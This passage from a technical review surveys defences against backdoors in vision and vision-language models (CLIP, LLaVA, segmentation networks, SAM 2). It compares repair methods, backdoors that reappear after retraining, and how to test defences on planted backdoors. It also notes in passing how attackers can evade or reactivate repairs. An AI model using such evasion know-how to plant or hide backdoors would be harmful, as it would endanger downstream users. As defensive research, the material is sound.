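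InverTune's second step is essential. When the researchers skipped it and used the change from the first step as the trigger, the average ASR over six attacks was 53.2% instead of 0.1%. That change exploits the weakness the backdoor created, but it doesn't activate the same neurons as the real trigger. InverTune needs about 50,000 clean images for the first two steps and only 64 for the last. It still lowers accuracy by three to seven points, and the user has to supply a list of candidate labels, so it could miss a target that isn't on the list.

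### Subtracting the backdoor

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a backdoor by first making it stronger. Their method, TBAR, trains a copy of the suspect model on images that carry the trigger and have the attacker's label. The resulting change in the weights should point in the direction of the backdoor, so the user subtracts a multiple of it from the suspect model:

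θ_clean = θ_suspect − α × (θ_strengthened − θ_suspect)

If a weight is 0.50 in the suspect model and 0.53 in the strengthened copy, setting α = 2 changes the weight to 0.50 − 2 × (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.44. The user raises α until the trigger stops working and checks clean accuracy on a few images along the way.

With the real trigger and 1,500 triggered examples, TBAR cut the attack success rate of four backdoors in the large CLIP model ViT-L/14 from nearly 100% to below 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points from about 75%. On the same models, CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs and lowered clean accuracy by four to six points, but the BadCLIP backdoor still had a success rate of 73.6%.

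Users rarely know the real trigger, so TBAR was also tested with triggers from DECREE, the scanner for encoders described earlier. On ViT-L/14, this left an ASR of 15.3% for a patch, 1.2% for a blended trigger and 0% for a trigger that warps the image. The low rates for the last two are surprising because DECREE looks for small patches. An imitation trigger may be enough if it activates the same weights. This approach could not be used against BadCLIP, which DECREE fails to detect.

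Mudjacking, a 2024 method by Hongbin Liu, Michael Reiter and Neil Gong, is for cases where the user has an image that the model got badly wrong, perhaps from a complaint or an input filter. It also needs a second image that shows the same kind of thing and that the model handles correctly. It locates the part of the bad image that caused the error, then adjusts the encoder's weights to give the bad image an embedding like that of the good one, to stop the suspected trigger from changing the embeddings of other images it is pasted onto, and to keep the embeddings of clean images the same. Locating the trigger is easiest when it is a patch. A trigger spread over the whole image has no single region to cut out, so a repair from one example is less likely to carry over to other images.

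### Removing hijacked directions

OrthoPurify, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the original public weights from which the suspect model's publisher started. Many users have these weights. The difference between the suspect and original weights contains the effects of both the publisher's legitimate training and the backdoor. The researchers found that honest and poisoned training change the weights in mostly the same directions. In their LLaVA-1.5 tests, most of the main directions of the two changes lay within 30 degrees of each other, but one direction of the poisoned change was more than 70 degrees from anything in the honest one. They call such a direction "hijacked".

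1. In each layer, subtract the original weights W_orig from the suspect weights W to get the change ΔW.
2. Train the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is too short to produce a good model, but it shows the directions that honest training would take.
3. Compare the ten main directions of the two changes, and put those of the suspect's directions that are more than 50 degrees off into a matrix D.
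4. Remove them: W_new = W − ΔW D Dᵀ.

For example, suppose one row of ΔW is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction D is (0, 1). For this row, ΔW D is 4, so the formula subtracts 4 × (0, 1) and leaves the legitimate part of the change, (3, 0), as it was.

OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in every test across two models, two tasks and six attacks. Clean quality usually stayed about the same or improved, but in the worst case a question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. It also worked when the attacker had altered only the image encoder. Against the attack by Liu and Zhang, which DECREE had missed, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, and the score for describing clean images rose from 121.1 to 123.1. For a backdoored CLIP ViT-L/14 classifying ImageNet images, the ASR fell from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

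Applying the method to models without a backdoor did little harm, so a user can run it as a precaution. An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the honest directions. The method still removed the backdoor in a test of this attack, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees. A user who doesn't expect such an attack would have no particular reason to lower the threshold.

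OrthoPurify depends on the original weights being clean. If the public model has a backdoor, the difference between the two sets of weights doesn't contain it, so the method leaves it in place. The method also can't repair other damage. One attack had cut Qwen3-VL's score for describing images to 25.0, compared with 66 to 79 for the other backdoored versions. The score was still 25.0 after the repair.

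### Backdoors that return

A low ASR after a repair can mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that it is too weak to show. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) distinguished these cases in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired classifiers further, with five passes through 1,000 images. These included fewer than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack. Clean models didn't learn the backdoor from so few examples, but the repaired ones did. The repairs tested included FT-SAM, I-BAU and ANP. For all three, ASR started low and rose quickly, recovering to about 82% on average for ANP.

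Min and colleagues attribute the backdoor's return after a little training to the repaired weights lying too close to the backdoored ones. When they gradually mixed the backdoored weights into the repaired ones, the attack success rate (ASR) soon rose again. Models trained on images with the real trigger and correct labels lay further from the backdoored weights and kept a low ASR. PAM, the defence they propose, imitates this by updating the repaired model with gradients computed at a point between the repaired and the backdoored weights, which pushes the two further apart.

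Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could reactivate a suppressed backdoor without poisoning the user's later training, by adding small perturbations to triggered images and sending them to the repaired model. The BI-BAU paper repeats both tests for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the table gives the averages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining | ASR with disturbed images |
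|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU, an adversarial unlearning method from 2023 | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

SAU has the third-lowest ASR after the repair but the highest after retraining, so the first poorly predicts the second. Some of the increase after retraining probably comes from the model learning the backdoor anew. Even the model that had trained on the real trigger reached 70.8% for one attack, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. That result accounts for most of its 10.0% average.

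Backdoors can also return in repaired CLIP models. Zhu and colleagues used CleanCLIP to repair a CLIP model with a simple patch backdoor, but brief retraining brought the attack success rate back up to 42.7%. Repairing the model with BI-BAU kept the rate low, with some loss of clean accuracy. This matters especially for foundation models because people who download a repaired encoder usually train it further, often on web images that an attacker may have poisoned again.

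### Retrain, replace, repair or filter

Replacing a backdoored model with a trusted one, such as the publisher's own copy, is the best choice whenever the trusted model can do the task. Even good repair methods reduce accuracy somewhat and may leave part of the backdoor behind.

Retraining is the next best choice if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one and the user has suitable images. Training a model like CLIP from scratch takes hundreds of millions of captioned images, but the user can start from the trusted public weights and repeat only the fine-tuning. The resulting model is free of any backdoor added during the original fine-tuning, provided the new training images are clean.

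Repair makes sense when the specialist trained on data that nobody else can get, such as hospital scans. A user who has the original public weights should try removing hijacked directions first, because this needs few clean examples and usually reduces quality only slightly. The published tests did not include segmentation models, however. A user who knows the trigger can train on triggered images with correct labels, which gave the most lasting repairs in the table above. Without the original weights or the trigger, the remaining methods are less dependable, and clean fine-tuning alone is not enough.

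A low attack success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If a repaired model fails on 5% of triggered images and the attacker can show it 20 different ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker can make far more than 20 attempts on a camera at a junction.

Putting an input filter in front of the suspect model is mainly a temporary measure, for example while a replacement is being trained, or when the model runs on a supplier's server and the user can't change its weights. The filter leaves the backdoor in place, and the earlier calculations showed that most of its alarms are false when triggers are rare. A filter is more useful in front of a repaired model, where it can catch some triggered images if later training revives the backdoor.

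## Defending segmentation models

Researchers developed most of the defences described so far for classifiers and encoders. Four groups have tried some of them on semantic segmentation models, which give every pixel a class, and one has tried them on SAM 2, mostly with poor results. RePAIR, a method from October 2026, suppressed backdoors almost completely in two semantic segmentation models. However, it relies on a fixed list of classes, which SAM and SAM 2 don't have.

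### The BADSEG benchmark

Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences against three older attacks and six of their own, built with their BADSEG framework. Three of the defences, fine-tuning, pruning and ABL (which unlearns the images a model learns fastest), are meant to produce a clean model. The other three, STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix, are meant to detect triggered images.

The table gives the ASR before and after the defences that act on the model. The researchers fine-tuned the model with 10 passes through a clean subset of 10% of the data. They pruned it by switching off the 10% of channels in the last layer that responded least to clean images.

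| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Car becomes road | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Road becomes car | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Pavement becomes road | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Single car disappears | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Only red cars disappear | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Influencer attack (Lan and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
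| OFBA, a 2023 attack | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| HBA, a 2021 attack | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning helped most, but the model still labelled about half of the car pixels as road. The attack success rate fell from 0.91 with 1% clean data to 0.62 with 5% and 0.53 with 10%, so a user with more images might get it lower. The researchers published no clean scores for the fine-tuned models, so the effect on ordinary quality is unknown.

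Pruning did almost nothing to disable the backdoor. A suggested explanation is that a segmentation model spreads a trigger's features over many positions and channels, so removing a few channels with low activation isn't enough.

ABL reduced the ASR somewhat and lowered the clean mIoU to between 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.63 for an untampered model. HBA's ASR was only 18% before ABL and 16% after, so there was hardly a backdoor to remove, although the researchers count HBA as an attack that ABL can mitigate because the ASR afterwards was low.

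### Why whole-image tests miss local changes

The three detectors did little better than guessing. They test whether an image as a whole is unusual, but a segmentation backdoor may change the labels in only a small part of it.

STRIP, which flags an image if its predictions stay unusually constant, can miss a backdoor that changes only a small part of a segmentation. Zhang, Tian and colleagues adapted it to segmentation by measuring the entropy at each pixel and combining the values into one score. Suppose this score is an average, and that clean images typically score 1.2 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold that rejects 1% of clean images would then be about 0.85. If a trigger turns a car covering 5% of the picture into road, and the entropy of the car's pixels drops from 1.2 to 0.2, the average falls only to 1.15 and the image passes. In a classifier, which makes one prediction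 per image, the same drop would lower the whole score to 0.2, and STRIP would flag the image.

Against the attack that makes a model label cars as road, STRIP caught 9% of triggered images. TeCo compares how well an image's predictions hold up under different corruptions, measured here by the overlap between the masks before and after each corruption. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 38% of triggered images and, judging by the published scores, flagged about 16% of clean ones. Beatrix, which looks for unusual combinations of internal features, caught 1% of triggered images.

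The reported AUCs for these tests were also close to 0.5, but not all of them are true AUCs. TeCo's value changes with the detection threshold, which a true AUC cannot do, and it matches the average of the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images passed at that threshold. The true AUCs could be somewhat higher, but plots of the STRIP and TeCo scores show heavy overlap between clean and triggered images.

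Beatrix needs one class per image, so the researchers used the class that covers the most pixels, often road. Using "car" for every image instead didn't help against the attack on cars, where Beatrix caught none of the 100 triggered images. Beatrix did better against the attack that turned pavement into road, catching 55 of 100 triggered images but also flagging 24 of 100 clean ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to the larger area that such an attack changes.

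The size of the affected area probably also explains ABL's poor results. In a poisoned street scene, most pixels still have correct labels, so the model's loss on the image falls at roughly the normal speed. The losses on clean and poisoned images overlapped too much for ABL to separate the two groups of images.

Backdoors are even harder to detect when the trigger is an ordinary object. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues tested four defences on their ConSeg attack, which uses triggers such as a motorcycle. STRIP, set to reject 2% of clean images, missed at least 98% of triggered ones on all three datasets. They also trained a detector on the images' frequencies, where artificial patterns often leave traces. It was 87% accurate on the influencer attack, whose trigger is a cartoon logo, but detected none of ConSeg's triggered images. ConSeg also kept more than 80% of its effectiveness after fine-tuning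 with 20% clean data.

### Segment Cleanse

Segment Cleanse (Mao et al., 2023) adapts Neural Cleanse to segmentation models. It tries to reconstruct a trigger that works on objects in the picture, then retrains the model to remove the backdoor. It needs clean images, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the target class.

Brosch and Maag ran the defence with 1,000 clean images. For each possible target class, they searched for a trigger using up to 100 passes through the images. They then used 20 passes to train the decoder, which turns the encoder's features into a label for each pixel.

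On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, Segment Cleanse reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 3.3% or less for four attacks that make the model label cars as road. ConSeg's ASR stayed at 86.23%, which suggests that the search found no trigger and the model was left unchanged. The ASR also remained above 94% when the attack made the model label cars as people or road as cars.

On SegFormer, a transformer, Segment Cleanse lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by no more than 14 percentage points for any attack. Retraining only the decoder may not be enough for SegFormer, because the altered encoder can keep passing it the same false features.

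### How RePAIR works

Brosch and Maag designed RePAIR to correct the model's output without changing its weights. They noticed that a backdoor can shift the model's final prediction much more than it shifts the features in the inner layers. When the model labels a triggered car as "road", its inner layers may still contain features typical of a car.

RePAIR needs the suspect model and a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may carry the trigger. For DeepLabV3+ it works as follows:

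1. **Classify each pixel from the inner layers.** RePAIR takes the features that the network computes just before its final part. For each class, it averages the features of the pixels that the model assigns to that class in other images. The pixel's inner class is the one whose average its own features most resemble.
2. **Infer the victim and target classes.** For every pair of classes, RePAIR counts the pixels whose inner class is the first and whose final class is the second. A pair with far more of these pixels than the others is probably the attacker's. If no pair stands out, RePAIR changes nothing.
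3. **Choose reference images.** RePAIR discards images in which the inner evidence for the victim class looks damaged. It needs at least 24 remaining images, covering at least 75% of the classes, and otherwise stays inactive.
4. **Locate suspect pixels.** These are mainly pixels with the target as their final class and the victim as their inner class. Other tests look for pixels whose inner evidence is weaker, for example by checking whether the target's lead over the victim is larger than in similar reference pixels.
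5. **Restore the suspect pixels.** RePAIR moves their features towards those of victim pixels in the reference images and runs the rest of the network again. If the target class still wins, it can raise the victim's score and lower the target's. It also cancels any new target labels that the repair creates outside the suspect area.

No single layer of SegFormer holds enough evidence, so RePAIR uses a small classifier to combine evidence from several layers. It trains this classifier on the model's own predictions, so it still needs no human labels.

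The second step depends on how many images in the pool carry the trigger. Suppose that, on clean images, 1% of pixels have the inner class "pavement" and the final class "road", because the two look alike, while only 0.2% have "car" and "road". If each triggered image adds another 6% of car-to-road pixels, and a share r of the pool is triggered, the car-to-road average is

0.002 + 0.06 × r

which exceeds 0.01 only when r is above about 13%. RePAIR also uses other cues, so the real limit may be lower. But someone who downloaded a model and has only clean images would give this count nothing to find. The method suits a user who trained on poisoned images better, because that user's training set contains the trigger.

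### The probability shift, with numbers

Brosch and Maag describe the attack as moving probability from the victim class to the target class:

q = p + ξ × (e_target − e_victim)

Here p is a pixel's list of class probabilities without the trigger, q is the list with the trigger, and ξ is the amount of probability moved. The lists e_target and e_victim have a 1 at the target class and the victim class, respectively, and 0 everywhere else.

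Suppose a car pixel has probabilities of 0.80 for car, 0.15 for road and 0.05 for everything else. If the trigger moves ξ = 0.50 from car to road, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and the model labels the pixel as road. The label changes once ξ exceeds half the original gap, (0.80 − 0.15)/2 = 0.325. Adding 0.50 back to car and subtracting it from road would undo the attack exactly, but RePAIR has no access to p or ξ.

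It therefore uses reference pixels to decide how much to correct. The last correction works on the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. With probabilities of 0.30 for car and 0.65 for road, the car score minus the road score is ln(0.30/0.65) = −0.77. If, based on the reference pixels, car should lead by 1.0, the correction has to change this difference by 1.77. The smallest change that does this raises the car score and lowers the road score by 0.89 each. The new probabilities are about 0.70 for car and 0.26 for road.

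The paper also proves a limit on the ASR that remains when RePAIR has found the right pair of classes:

ASR after ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m) × r] + n

Here, m is the share of successfully attacked pixels that have lost their inner evidence, r is the share of located pixels that the repair fails to fix, and n covers new target labels that the repair creates by mistake. With an original ASR of 95%, m = 2%, r = 3% and n = 0, the limit is 4.7%. If m is 50% instead, the limit rises to 48.9%.

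The result therefore depends on whether that evidence survives. Brosch and Maag tested only attacks that plant the backdoor by poisoning training images. An attacker who controls the training can alter the inner layers directly, as in the two-stage attack on SAM 2, and may leave much weaker evidence.

### RePAIR's results

The main tests used Cityscapes and eight backdoored versions of each network. These are the ASRs for DeepLabV3+, in percent. The last row gives the mIoU on clean images, averaged over the eight models.

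| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Segment Cleanse | ABL | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer attack, variant NNI | 88.6 | 56.4 | 0.4 | 83.9 | 1.2 |
| Influencer attack, variant PRL | 97.4 | 12.4 | 0.9 | 94.6 | 1.0 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| OFBA | 60.8 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| BADSEG, car becomes road | 95.5 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| BADSEG, car becomes person | 97.0 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 1.0 |
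| BADSEG, road becomes car | 96.9 | 86.4 | 96.9 | 86.2 | 0.5 |
| BADSEG, pavement becomes road | 96.8 | 97.7 | 37.0 | 92.2 | 7.9 |
| Clean mIoU, average | 73.3 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 41.0 | 74.5 |

RePAIR is the only defence in the table that worked against every attack. The highest attack success rate (ASR) after RePAIR was 7.86%, for the attack that makes the model label pavement as road, perhaps because the two classes have similar features. On SegFormer, the ASR after RePAIR was at most 0.54%, and it was zero for six of the eight attacks.

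Brosch and Maag's clean score, mIoU-B, is the mean IoU on clean inputs, so it is an ordinary clean-quality check. Untampered models scored 78.74% for DeepLabV3+ and 80.46% for SegFormer. RePAIR raised the average for the backdoored DeepLabV3+ models from 73.28% to 74.50%, presumably because it also corrected some ordinary confusions between the two classes. For SegFormer it lowered the average from 75.80% to 72.30%. That average loss is moderate, but the models varied widely, and the worst of the eight repaired models scored only about 53%. The attack had already reduced the worst undefended model to about 48%.

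These scores do not measure how often RePAIR restores the correct class, since relabelling a car pixel from "road" to "pavement" also lowers the ASR. The paper's other score, mIoU-A, is the same as poisoned benign accuracy, so it leaves out the victim pixels. RePAIR pushes suspect pixels towards the victim class, so most of them probably get the right label. Users should still measure the victim class's IoU on triggered images before relying on this.

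The results were weaker on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which most pictures show one or a few objects and everything else is "background". The attacks turned people into background. With DeepLabV3+, RePAIR left an ASR between 5.41% and 19.67%:

| Attack on PASCAL VOC, DeepLabV3+ | ASR before | ASR after RePAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer attack, variant NNI | 12.21% | 5.41% |
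| Influencer attack, variant PRL | 15.03% | 5.45% |
| ConSeg | 16.12% | 7.05% |
| OFBA | 99.71% | 8.51% |
| BADSEG | 92.14% | 19.67% |

Three of these attacks barely worked even before the defence, so only the last two rows are a real test of it. Background is a mixture of unrelated things, and models often confuse the edges of people with it, so an attack is harder to distinguish from ordinary errors. SegFormer again did much better, with at most 0.50% left. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, none of the attacks reached an ASR of 5%, so there was nothing to repair.

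### Conflicting results for fine-tuning and ABL

The studies report different results for how well fine-tuning works, even when they use the same share of clean data (10%) and the same number of passes (10). All the attacks in this table make the model label cars as road.

| Study | Network and dataset | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | influencer, basic version | 93.0% | 7.7% | not given |
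| Lan and colleagues | DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | influencer, NNI | 95.5% | 55.1% | not given |
| Brosch and Maag | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | influencer, NNI | 88.6% | 56.4% | fell by half on average |
| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, BDD100K | BADSEG | 94.3% | 52.9% | not given |
| Brosch and Maag | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | BADSEG | 95.5% | 13.4% | fell by half on average |
| Brosch and Maag | SegFormer, Cityscapes | BADSEG | 87.4% | 86.5% | fell by 3 points on average |

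The type of attack accounts for part of the spread. Lan and colleagues got very different results for two versions of their attack on the same network, and their result for the NNI version is close to Brosch and Maag's.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the network and the training settings. On DeepLabV3+, fine-tuning cut BADSEG's ASR to 13.4% but roughly halved the models' clean mIoU. All eight fine-tuned models scored below 57%, against 78.74% for an untampered one, so a user would reject them on a clean-quality check. On SegFormer, fine-tuning barely affected either the models' clean quality or their backdoors. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Zhang, Tian and colleagues published clean scores after fine-tuning, so their lower ASRs may also have come with a large loss of clean quality.

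ABL shows the same trade-off. Against the attack that turns cars into road, Zhang, Tian and colleagues measured an ASR of 78% after ABL and a clean mIoU of 0.59. Brosch and Maag measured ASRs of 17.3% on DeepLabV3+ and 62.5% on SegFormer, but the average clean mIoU after ABL was only 41.0% and 22.5%, respectively. A low ASR may therefore reflect poor segmentation overall rather than removal of the backdoor.

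Brosch and Maag's settings probably explain much of the damage. They ran 20 passes to isolate suspicious images and 5 to unlearn them, but left out the long phase of normal training in the original ABL. Their table therefore gives good reason to avoid ABL in that form, but doesn't measure its best performance on segmentation.

### Defences on SAM 2

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried fine-tuning, pruning, spectral signatures, STRIP and PGBD as defences on a SAM 2 model with their two-stage backdoor, which makes the prompted object disappear. PGBD, from *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), repairs a classifier with a few passes of fine-tuning on clean images. Zhang and Sun's team adapted it to SAM 2.

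| Defence | mIoU, point | ASR, point | mIoU, box | ASR, box | mIoU, mask | ASR, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 93.0% | 0.852 | 92.2% | 0.895 | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | 0.655 | 97.4% | 0.860 | 90.8% | 0.891 | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 10% clean data | 0.784 | 97.8% | 0.804 | 98.4% | 0.885 | 44.1% |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 0.538 | 98.2% | 0.843 | 96.6% | 0.888 | 42.4% |
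| Spectral signatures | 0.820 | 97.9% | 0.866 | 88.8% | 0.890 | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 0.834 | 97.9% | 0.876 | 92.2% | 0.891 | 53.0% |
| PGBD | 0.544 | 91.5% | 0.847 | 91.9% | 0.895 | 45.3% |

No defence lowered the ASR by more than six percentage points, and several raised it. Fine-tuning on 10% clean data improved the mIoU with point prompts and lowered it with box prompts, but raised the ASR to about 98% with both. With mask prompts, clean quality hardly changed and the ASR fell from 48.3% to 44.1%, although the paper's text describes the change in ASR as an increase.

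With point prompts, the backdoored model scored 0.834 after STRIP, compared with 0.642 for untampered SAM 2. A user who chose the model with the best clean score would have picked the backdoored one, which loses the object in 97.9% of triggered frames.

Some details of the test are unclear. STRIP and spectral signatures only detect suspicious inputs, so the researchers presumably removed the flagged frames and retrained the model, which would explain the higher clean scores. PGBD and pruning five channels also have identical point-prompt mIoU, J&F and ASR, which may be a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall result, since every defence left the point-prompt ASR above 90%.

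### How stronger prompts protect the user

The type of prompt made more difference than any of the defences. With the patch trigger and no defence, the ASR was 48.3% with a mask prompt, about half the rate with a point or box prompt. The same pattern held for three other triggers and on a second dataset. The outline in a mask prompt probably stays in SAM 2's memory and helps it find the object in later frames even when the trigger is present.

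Boxes protected much less than masks and made a clear difference only for the weakest trigger. For that trigger, the ASR on the DAVIS videos was 64.9% with points, 52.2% with boxes and 26.3% with masks.

Mask prompts protect only partially. In other settings the attack success rate with mask prompts was much higher, at 74.3% when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data and 88.6% for BioSAM2. Drawing a mask also takes work, though in some jobs, such as following a tumour through the slices of a scan, a specialist may already outline the object in the first image.

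A user could also compare the results of two prompts on the same video. In the patch-trigger experiment, the point prompt gave an empty mask in 93.0% of triggered frames and the mask prompt in 48.3%, so in at least 44.7% of the frames only the point prompt gave an empty mask. Untampered SAM 2 should rarely show this pattern on clean videos, since its rate of empty masks on triggered frames was only 2.1% with point prompts and zero with mask prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison as a detector. It would miss frames in which the backdoor works with both prompts, and a user would need to measure its false alarms on videos where objects do pass out of sight.

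### Could RePAIR work for SAM?

RePAIR can't be applied to SAM or SAM 2 as it stands. It begins by comparing each pixel with the average features of every class, but SAM only decides whether a pixel belongs to the object the user marked. The same pixel can be inside the mask for one prompt and outside it for another, and a click on a car door might mean the door or the whole car. There is therefore no fixed "object" class whose features RePAIR could average.

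A version for SAM could use the prompt as the reference. If the user clicks on a car, the features around the click show how the inner layers represent the car. A large area with similar features that is missing from the mask would be suspicious. This check would be most useful against attacks that erase a mask, but it could raise false alarms because parts of a scene can look alike without belonging to the same object.

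The two-stage attack on SAM 2 would be a hard case for RePAIR because it trains the encoder to give every triggered frame nearly the same embedding. The evidence that RePAIR needs may be gone by the encoder's last layer. Earlier layers might still contain it, but the published experiments don't test this. The attacks on SAM by Zhang, Tian and colleagues poison the training data instead, so they may leave more evidence. The researchers report no defence results for SAM.

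RePAIR fits better when a specialist has adapted SAM to one fixed task, such as outlining tumours. There are then only two classes, and an attack can only change tumour to "not tumour" or the reverse. But "not tumour" would be a mixed class like the background in PASCAL VOC, where RePAIR did worse on DeepLabV3+. With SAM 3, a user could treat each text prompt as a class if the system uses only a limited set of prompts.

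As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published defence designed for promptable segmentation models, though Zhang, Sun and colleagues call for one. Until one exists, the case for replacing or retraining a suspect model instead of repairing it is especially strong for SAM 2.

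## Testing whether a defence worked

A user who has scanned or repaired a suspect model can't check the result directly without the attacker's trigger. But they can plant backdoors with known triggers in copies of a trusted model, run the same defence on those copies and count how often it works. The count applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, and cryptographic proofs show that no efficient test can find every backdoor.

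### A test with planted backdoors

Suppose a hospital wants to use a specialist version of SAM 2 and has Meta's original weights. It could test its defence in six steps:

1. Write down every setting and threshold of the defence, and what will count as success, before the test begins.
2. Make clean copies. Train several copies of Meta's weights on trusted images, as nearly as possible in the way the specialist did.
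3. Make backdoored copies of several kinds. The triggers should include a small patch, a pattern over the whole image and an ordinary object. Some backdoors should erase masks and others distort them. Some should come from poisoned images and others from altered weights. A colleague should make these copies and keep the list of which is which, so that the people running the defence don't know.
4. Measure the ASR and the clean score of every copy, and leave out backdoors that barely work.
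5. Run the whole defence on all the copies, including any scan, repair and input filter.
6. Put the copies through the final adaptation, such as the last round of fine-tuning or compression, and measure everything again.

Without the fourth step, a defence can appear to stop a backdoor that hardly worked in the first place, as ABL did with the HBA attack. The last step is necessary because further training can restore a removed backdoor or activate one that did not work before.

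The test is practical for SAM 2. Training ten clean and ten backdoored copies would take about 44 hours on one server, based on the training times reported for the two-stage attack. The hospital should store the backdoored copies separately from its normal models and delete them afterwards, because staff could mistake one for the real model.

A user without the original weights can plant a second backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and check whether the repair removes it. This gives some evidence about whether the repair works but none about false alarms, because the user has no copy known to be clean.

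The results need four measures together, because a useless defence can get a perfect result on any one of them:

| Measure | Useless defence with a perfect result |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | one that flags every model |
| False-alarm rate | one that flags no model |
| Remaining ASR | a repair that ruins the model |
| Clean score | a repair that changes nothing |

Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting the computing time that a defence adds. The user should report results for each kind of backdoor separately. If a repair leaves an attack success rate of 1% for nine kinds and 90% for the tenth, the average is 9.9%, but an attacker can simply use the tenth. The user should set thresholds on models that are not in the test, and leave at least one kind of backdoor out of tuning.

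### How many trials are enough

Suppose a user pastes a planted trigger onto 300 images after the repair and the attack never succeeds. If the true ASR is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1% the chance is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A trigger with an ASR of 1% or more would therefore have succeeded at least once in 95% of such tests, so the user can say with 95% confidence that this trigger's ASR is below about 1%. For n trials without a success, the upper limit is

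1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is 9.5% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. If the attack succeeds 3 times in 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

The limit applies only to the tested trigger, on images like those in the test. It can fail even for that trigger under other conditions, as with the backdoor that acts only on red cars.

A user who tests 20 triggers with 300 trials each has 20 chances of measuring a misleadingly low ASR. To be 95% confident that all 20 have an ASR below 1%, the user needs about 600 trials for each, with no successful attacks. If the 300 trials are frames from three videos, and the frames of each video succeed or fail together, the user effectively has three trials. Even if none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the ASR is 63%.

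Some untampered models produce empty masks, so a repaired model's rate of empty masks should be compared with the reference model's rather than with zero. At the rate measured for untampered SAM 2 with point prompts, about six of 300 triggered frames would have an empty mask.

The sample size for a detection rate is the number of models tested. If a scanner catches all ten backdoored copies, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and if it flags none of ten clean copies, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, it must catch 59 out of 59 backdoored copies. These limits assume that the planted backdoors are a random sample of those the user might meet, but real attackers have no reason to choose backdoors that fit this assumption.

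### How researchers have tested their defences

Few published defences have gone through a test like this. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Most papers used ResNet networks. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Poisoned images usually had wrong labels and visible triggers.

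Many papers also left out clean accuracy. About 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported it, and about 5% of papers overall reported running time. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences themselves, with default settings, in more than 3,000 experiments covering five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The table gives some of their averages for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The first two columns of figures are for training data that was 1% poisoned, and the last is for training data with no poison.

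| Defence | When it acts | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | after training | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Metasift | before training | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| I-BAU | after training | 24.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| NAD | after training | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | during training | 63.5% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| BadExpert | while the model is in use | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

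AIBD has an attack success rate (ASR) of almost zero because it ruined the classifiers, while BadExpert kept them accurate but left most of the backdoors working. A paper could make either method look excellent by reporting only ASR or only clean accuracy.

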